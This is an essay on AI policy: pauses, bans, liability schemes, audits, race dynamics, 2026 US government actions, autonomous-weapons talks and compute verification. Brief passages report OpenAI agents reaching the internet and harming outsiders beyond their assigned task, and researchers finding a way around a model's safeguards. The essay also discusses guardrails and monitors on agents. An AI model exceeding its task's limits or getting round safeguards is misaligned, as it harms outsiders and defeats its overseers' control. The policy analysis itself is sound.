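Pausing the development of advanced AI could lead to millions of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year pause would result in 20 million deaths that it would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. A supporter of a pause may well think a year of safety work would achieve this, and anyone who counts future generations needs a smaller reduction. On these numbers, someone who counts only people alive today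 and puts the total risk of extinction below 0.25% should oppose the pause.

The estimate probably overstates the harm a pause would do. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models while work on more capable ones stopped, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, they have barely begun to use them. New medicines also need clinical trials, which take years however quickly a model designs the drug. But this argument applies only to a pause that leaves existing and narrow systems alone. Aguirre's wording explicitly does this, but the Sanders–Casar bill may not.

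### Definitions that catch ordinary AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examines the text of that bill, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy superintelligence or a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Two of these traits are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models could already do both. By their account, the permanent ban would cover products already in use. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

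The main definition has a similar problem, because a court could reasonably find that the leading models already met it by late 2026. By then, AI matched or exceeded human performance in a broad range of tasks, and Amodei writes that it is surpassing people "in domain after domain".

Supporters can reply that a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, because it may be too late to enforce one afterwards. Listing warning signs is a sensible way to apply a ban early, but a warning sign is a better reason to inspect a system than to outlaw it permanently. Congress could have these signs trigger a review and ban only the systems that fail it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans.

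A narrower bill would still need to define which kinds of self-improvement it covers. AI companies have used models for years to write code and filter data, and Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum from such routine work to models that build their successors with no human involved. The waiting period avoids having to say exactly where on that spectrum the danger starts, but someone must still decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. A developer could release many small improvements, each too minor to trigger a wait. Comparing every model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of the one just before it, would close that loophole.

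### Who would hold the power to forbid?

An agency able to enforce these rules would be very powerful. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an earlier Senate bill from 2025 that would have fined developers at least $1 million a day and required the government to prepare options up to "potential nationalization". An administration with such powers could punish a company whose owners had criticised it, or take over a forbidden system and use it.

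Companies might also shape the rules to favour themselves. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, though he does not object to regulation. A waiting period for frontier companies would at least bind the leader first and let followers catch up. Licences and audits hold followers back if they cost a small company as much as a large one.

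Leaving AI unregulated would also leave power concentrated. A handful of executives already decide how fast to build systems that affect everyone, and the owner of a system far ahead of all others could become harder to control than any agency. Legislators can split up the power to forbid by having one body test models and another decide whether to block them, with a right of appeal to a court. Each blocking order could expire after a few months unless the agency published new evidence. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would also leave companies open to lawsuits even when they had obeyed every rule, so an agency's mistaken approval of a model could not protect its maker from paying for the harm.

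Courts will find it harder to check secret government work than a company's work. A ban would therefore need to cover military and intelligence laboratories, with inspectors who do not report to the people running them. Governments would resist this more than any other part of a ban, since those are the laboratories they would most want to exempt.

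## Can rules favour safer kinds of AI?

A government unwilling to forbid dangerous AI can still try to get safer kinds developed first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. For example, a government might fund vaccines and air filters while restricting experiments that make viruses more contagious.

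*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that countries may struggle to coordinate a delay. Speeding up protection needs less agreement, because a single government or charity can fund research alone. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) points out that slow adoption gives people time to find remedies, which become harder to find as use spreads. Faster research can replace some of that delay. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of making a technology safe. Their chance of succeeding within five years is 41%. If extra funding raised the yearly chance to 20%, their five-year chance would be 67%, a level that would take more than ten years to reach without the funding.

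In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back harmful technologies without holding back useful ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that the parts of technology are too "intertwined", and that attempts to separate secret military science from open science last perhaps five years. In AI, for example, researchers who worried about safety helped develop a way to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which intensified the race those researchers feared. Still, five years is a long time in AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

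### Two schemes that reward safety with lower liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer proposed an American agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The companies that made, sold or operated an uncertified system would face strict liability, and a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. If every company behind a certified system were insolvent, a public fund would pay a victim who had won in court.

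To get a certificate, a developer would give the agency its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings. Developers could test unfinished systems without facing strict liability if they followed the agency's rules for closed environments, which might forbid any connection to a network. OpenAI would probably have lost that exemption in July 2026, when its agents reached the internet. It is less clear whether Hugging Face could then have claimed damages without proving carelessness, because Scherer applies strict liability in one passage only to systems offered for commercial sale or use, and in another to anyone who develops a system without a certificate.

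A certificate is worth most to developers whose systems leave the most expected harm, and they should find it hardest to get. In the earlier example, the developer who tested an agent for two weeks still left $4 million of expected harm. It would pay that amount under strict liability and nothing under negligence, so it would pay up to $4 million for a certificate. A developer whose system left $40 million of expected harm would pay up to $40 million. The scheme therefore depends on the agency's tests being good enough to screen out the second developer.

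The reward is too small to influence a developer that risks a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. The developer in the earlier example imposed $1 billion of expected harm on society but expected to lose only $10 million itself, so it would not get a certificate that cost more than that.

American law already protects some approved products from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the strictest federal review. If officials approve a bad device, the patient usually bears the loss. Scherer's proposal would leave victims better off, because they could still sue for negligence.

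Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would base liability on what a system can do. *Keep The Future Human* (2025) singles out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre calls a system autonomous if it can carry out complex actions or multi-step tasks with little supervision. It is general if it can do a wide range of things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

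Companies that create or host a system with all three properties would face strict liability, and their executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbour", an exemption that would return it to ordinary negligence rules, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, took relatively little computing to train, or was reliably safe and controllable. An agency or approved auditor would check the evidence. Aguirre would also require developers to get a licence before training a system with all three properties.

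The safe harbour based on computing would need constant revision. Aguirre would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and set the limit for this safe harbour at 10²⁶ or lower. According to a figure Aguirre cites, the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, developers could build a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations with about 10²⁶ two and a half years later.

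The table applies both schemes to three products. The entries are judgements about how officials and courts would probably decide.

| Product | Scherer's scheme | Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A program that reads medical images | Certificate for particular scans, after which patients must prove negligence | Negligence rules, because it is narrow and leaves decisions to a doctor |
| A coding agent | Certificate for use in a closed environment, strict liability elsewhere | Negligence rules if it can do little besides coding, otherwise strict liability |
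| A general agent with its own email and bank accounts | Probably no certificate, so strict liability for developer, seller and operator | Strict liability, and approval before training |

Coding agents are the hardest to classify. Customers buy them to write software, but the underlying model can usually do other things, such as plan a holiday or break into a server. A court might call a coding agent narrow if it looked only at the product, but not if it looked at the model. Looking at the model makes more sense if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because OpenAI's agents did their damage by using their abilities on outsiders, which their assigned task did not require.

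Frequent updates are a bigger problem for Scherer's scheme. It includes a fast track for new versions of certified systems, but if a review took six months and a model led the market for three, the certificate would arrive after many customers had switched to newer models. Rachum-Twaig (2020) suggests a lighter approach in which the law sets required levels of care in advance. A company would be liable if it fell short of them and would otherwise face only the ordinary tort rules.

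Both schemes would make the developer of the general agent strictly liable, but only Scherer's would also make the developer's customers liable. Under Scherer's scheme, a business that let an uncertified agent pay its bills could have to cover a victim's whole loss if the developer went bankrupt. Aguirre's liability rules cover the companies that create or host a model, not its end users.

### Tools without goals

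Narrow tools are the most mature alternative to general agents. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Aguirre says it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Narrow tools are less likely to escape human control, but people can still misuse them. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that when they made a drug-design program favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

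Yoshua Bengio has proposed a general AI system that would have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) named it Scientist AI and suggested using it for research and as a guardrail on AI agents. Developers train today's models first to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose.

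Their design begins with the training data. If a claim that a bridge is safe appears on a website, software would record that the claim appeared there on a certain date, not that the bridge is safe. The model would then have to explain the claim, whose author might be right, mistaken or dishonest. It would learn from such records to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Training would never reward the model for what happens after people act on its answers, so it would not be rewarded for manipulating them. Separate software would carry out any actions, and would withhold an answer if the model predicted that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

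Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model of this kind. To do serious harm, the model would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. A neural network's mistakes are not independent, so the proof instead assumes that coordinated mistakes are rare before training and that training doesn't happen to favour them.

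The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the model. The researchers also specify what the data-labelling software must do but do not supply a finished method. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on distinguishing claims from facts.

Scientist AI therefore remains a research project. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build it, started with $40 million, which is about 12 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test Scientist AI's main parts. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would estimate the risk that another company's agent was about to do harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

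Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics think Scientist AI may come too late because frontier models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. This objection applies less to a guardrail, which only has to recognise harmful actions, not match the agent at every task. But a guardrail must make few mistakes. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would stop about ten times a day, and its owner would be tempted to turn the guardrail off.

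### California's retreat from legal protection

California considered rewarding certification much more generously than Scherer would. Under the first version of SB 813, a developer could have defeated a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its system, unless the developer had harmed someone intentionally. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers.

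The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom, the non-profit sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a few organisations were qualified. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was seeking similar laws in other states.

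Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers no immunity and doesn't require audits. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing expert auditors. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors.

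This leaves developers with a small incentive to get audited. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim, and an audit would lower the chance that a jury finds it negligent from 50% to 40%. The audit would save it $1 million on average, whereas the original defence would have saved it $5 million. California was probably right not to go that far, because nobody yet has tests reliable enough to justify taking away a victim's right to compensation. Its approach lets a profession of auditors develop before the state decides how far to trust them.

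SB 813 lets developers choose and pay their auditors, though payment can't depend on the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this restriction on payment isn't enough protection. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. California could adopt the same arrangement for AI and still keep audits voluntary.

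Voluntary audits also miss developers who expect to fail. In 2024 Anthropic favoured developing a testing system gradually, but it now wants compulsory testing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

### What governments can buy and fund

Governments can also make safer technologies more profitable by buying them. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies produced, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to just over $2, and private customers were buying most of them.

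A government can promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. From 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumonia vaccines suited to poor countries, and paid only for doses that met their requirements. A health service could similarly promise to buy an AI guardrail that caught 95% of harmful actions in a secret test and blocked fewer than one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would pay only once somebody had built one. But public buyers don't always favour caution. An army, for example, may pay most for weapons that need the least supervision.

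Public research money can steer developers towards narrow tools by paying for the data those tools need. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures from an archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, largely with public funding. Aguirre wants the United States to fund similar scientific projects, along with secure chips and mathematical proofs that an AI system has a working off switch.

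In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when a country can't easily compensate workers who lose out to AI, it should favour inventions that raise demand for their labour, and so their wages. The case for this is stronger in countries with weak welfare systems. It also grows at first as machines replace more work, but eventually declines, because once labour is worth very little, redistributing income helps people more than trying to preserve the value of their work.

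Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), point out that American taxes already steer technology in the other direction. By their account, a company pays more than 25% in tax on what it spends on workers, but less than 5% on equipment and software. They propose making these rates more equal and subsidising technologies that help workers do more. The evidence that fuel prices redirected car makers' inventions suggests that such measures could work.

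But helping workers and keeping control of AI are different aims. A medical image reader that replaced radiologists would be easy to control but bad for radiologists' wages. An agent that made a small business's staff much more productive might raise their pay but be harder to control, because it would hold the passwords to all the business's accounts. A subsidy for technologies that raise wages would therefore need separate safety conditions.

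### Would customers still choose agents?

Many customers prefer agents. In 2026 companies sell agents that write software, send email and buy things. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent are less likely than beginners to approve its actions one by one. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

Liability can change that preference when the expected harm is large enough. Suppose an agent saves a business $10,000 a year, while a tool that waits for a person's approval saves $6,000. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm to outsiders, strict liability adds $1,000 a year to its expected cost. The business still buys the agent, and it should, because the agent saves more than the tool even after the harm is paid for. If the harm would be $1 million, liability adds $10,000 and the business buys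 the tool. The popularity of agents is therefore a stronger objection where the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay, and a legislature would also need licensing in those cases.

Customers who buy AI tools may turn them into agents. A programmer can do this to a model that only answers questions by writing a short program that requests the next step from the model, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. Under Scherer's scheme, a court would determine when somebody changed a certified system, and strict liability would apply from that point. This works well against a company that adds such a program and has money to lose, but poorly against an individual who downloads a model.

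Aguirre proposes counting a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. That closes the loophole, but few of the general models on sale in 2026 could meet this condition. Scientist AI has a similar difficulty. Wiblin reports that Bengio believes its predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research.

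Companies will also design products to fit the most lenient category. American fuel-economy rules were looser for light trucks than for cars, so in 2004 Subaru raised its Outback enough to count as a truck. An AI company could split a general agent into ten "narrow" programs that work together, or hire somebody to approve its actions without checking them. Splitting an agent up can also be legitimate, since Aguirre recommends building powerful systems from separate parts that people can monitor. An inspector would therefore have to test whether somebody could understand and stop the whole system.

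Officials may favour the wrong design. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers for AI based on logical reasoning. It spent about $400 million, but the industry adopted other designs. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies follow them. Japan's mistake mainly cost money, since competitors remained free to try other designs. A liability rule that wrongly classed a promising design as dangerous could do more damage by driving investors away from it. Rewarding any system that passes a test of whether people can control it reduces this risk, although officials must still choose the test.

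Rules that make agents safer are therefore more likely to succeed in the current market than rules that try to replace them with tools. A business might refuse to give up an agent that pays its suppliers, but accept a guardrail, a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers in return for a lower liability risk. It would keep most of the savings, and a malfunctioning agent could do much less harm.

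## Do rules survive competition between companies and states?

A guardrail or a spending limit takes some of a developer's time and money, so whether a safety rule lasts depends partly on whether rival companies and countries have to obey it too.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to work carefully or fast. The table shows what they earn, with the first developer's result given first.

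| | Second is careful | Second is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First is careful | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| First is fast | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The first developer earns 1 more by going fast, whatever the second does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the second is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the second goes fast. The second developer is in the same position, so both go fast and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when developers fully understand the danger.

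A penalty of more than 1 for going fast makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, going fast earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, less than care earns in either case. Both developers are then careful, and each earns 3 without paying the penalty. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. If a regulator catches only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 4 for the average penalty per violation to exceed 1.

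If the penalty applies only to the first developer, that developer works carefully and earns 1, while its rival goes fast and earns 4. The regulated developer is worse off than with no rule, which gives it a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

Developers who expect to meet again may not need a regulator, because each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is. If mutual care earns each developer 3 per round, and cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, then cheating is worse when the chance of another round is above 50%. But each developer has to be able to see the other cheat, and the arrangement fails if the winner of a race takes everything, because there is then no later round.

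The result also changes if two fast developers would probably cause a disaster that left each with 0. Against a fast rival, a careful developer would then get 1 and a fast one 0, so each would do better to be careful even if the other was not. Many disputes about restraint are about this payoff, because people disagree about whether the worst outcome is a race or coming second.

### What a race adds

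*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can choose any level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, so the model can show how much safety a developer will give up, which a choice between two options cannot. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

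A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

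s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is 1, two fully hostile teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases with the same μ.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
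| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about one's own and rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak must take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. The race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking. If μ doubles to 2, the chance of disaster with two fully hostile teams falls to between 0% and 42%, depending on what the teams know.

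Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research in which taking risks gains little. They assume that a race has one winner and that safety always costs speed, which is too pessimistic where careful work also makes a better product. Teams in their model also can't see each other's level of safety or promise one. Knowing a rival's ability makes the race more dangerous, but knowing its precautions could let both sides make a deal. Publishing inspection reports might therefore slow the race, even though publishing rankings of the best models speeds it up.

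### What bound American developers in 2026

Fear of falling behind shaped American policy in early 2026. In April, Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. President Trump planned to sign an order on testing such models on 21 May, but held off over concern that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

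The order Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without a supporting statute.

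Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different law. Anthropic received a letter under the export-control rules that barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

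Researchers at Amazon raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable's safeguards, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. If so, this was the one-sided case in the two-developer game, because the rule stopped one company while its rivals sold the same ability. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was right.

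The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a customer who types a question receives an answer and never sees the model. Officials had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Officials could reply that a rival can train its own model on a very large number of such answers, a practice called distillation. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later the government lifted the restrictions, though it let only approved American organisations use Mythos.

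Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, such requests were voluntary in name only. Officials allowed a broad launch in July. They finished the framework for future reviews in August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

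On 29 September, five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of control: checks on each model during training and use, an internal team to test those checks, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems. Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as a success (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

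| Measure | Who it applied to | Legally binding? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Developers of the most capable models | No | None in the order |
| Export-control letter of 12 June | Anthropic | Yes, until 30 June, on a disputed basis | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | No | Unstated |
| Accord of 29 September | Six companies | No | Embarrassment |
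| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |

OpenAI's response suggests that a request can work when a company expects to be forced to comply if it refuses. But a penalty that depends on an official's discretion is a poor guide to behaviour, because developers can't tell how much care they must take to avoid it. Anthropic said that applying the standard used for Fable to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

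The accord has the opposite weakness. It covers most of the leading American developers, so none of them need feel that they are the only one being careful, but it doesn't reduce the reward for moving fast. It might still have some legal effect if a company broke its promise and customers or investors sued for deception.

### Overriding state law

While federal policy relied mostly on promises, California had binding rules, and New York's were due to start in January. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to follow California's law if it wanted customers in California. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so they can fairly complain about having to satisfy many states at once. A single national law would be simpler, but if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them with anything as strong, it would remove most of the binding AI safety rules in the United States.

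A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) links the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. The December order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress has been reluctant to go further. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision blocking state AI rules from a budget bill.

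In September 2026, a compromise that paired overriding state laws with national safety rules looked possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have overridden state laws but also imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national rules at the time (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By the day of the White House accord, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

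Opponents of licensing are suspicious of companies that ask for it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing system can become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from newcomers. The accord could lead to this, because its signatories, six large companies, agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If Congress later made those standards law, the six would have written the rules for their smaller rivals.

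Lobbying for a rule doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a company that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound too. Whether the rule would cost newcomers more than leading companies is better evidence of the company's motive.

Politicians can misuse rules too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June directive may have been retaliation, because Anthropic had clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. The timing hints at retaliation, but officials soon asked OpenAI to hold back its own model, so a real worry about hacking fits the events at least as well.

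### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments face the same problem as companies, but no regulator has authority over them. Their longest attempt to agree on limits for autonomous machines concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers.

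Members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so in May 2014. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. At a conference in 2021, they failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft, by 2026, elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether it would be binding.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. If each were independently 99% likely to accept a text, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time. In practice, most members accept most texts, and a few powerful ones decide the outcome.

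The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states in favour of or open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate the protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year.

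Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark words that members have not agreed on. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand. Supporters kept weakening the text overnight to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 am on Saturday the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 am "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

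The members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross's view is more convincing, because the new mandate closely resembles the 2023 mandate and still lets any member veto an agreement.

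The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. The majority replied that they were not written with automated targeting in mind. The laws do leave it unclear who is responsible when a machine picks the wrong target and nobody intended the attack. Armies also have a practical reason to want autonomy. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is harder to stop.

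States that want a treaty can negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which requires consensus. In 1996 CCW members agreed only modest limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 signed a complete ban in December 1997. Governments banned cluster bombs the same way in 2008. States can also turn to the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it within days. In November 2025, 156 states voted in an Assembly committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and five voted against, including Russia and the United States.

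The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet most of the countries that had made landmines stopped. But five members that border Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted mines to defend themselves against a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but an army could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one with a software update. A treaty could more easily forbid conduct that people can observe after an attack, such as using machines to target people without an operator, and require armies to keep records of who approved each strike.

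### Could inspectors check a limit on AI?

Training powerful AI takes a lot of specialised equipment, which gives limits on it an advantage over limits on autonomous weapons. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Hardware is the most promising place to start, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips.

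Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized town.

Inspectors could easily find such a building, but they would have more trouble telling what its chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and developers would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their snapshots with the records, and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the two matched. If 1% of a country's chips were being used for a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of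 those.

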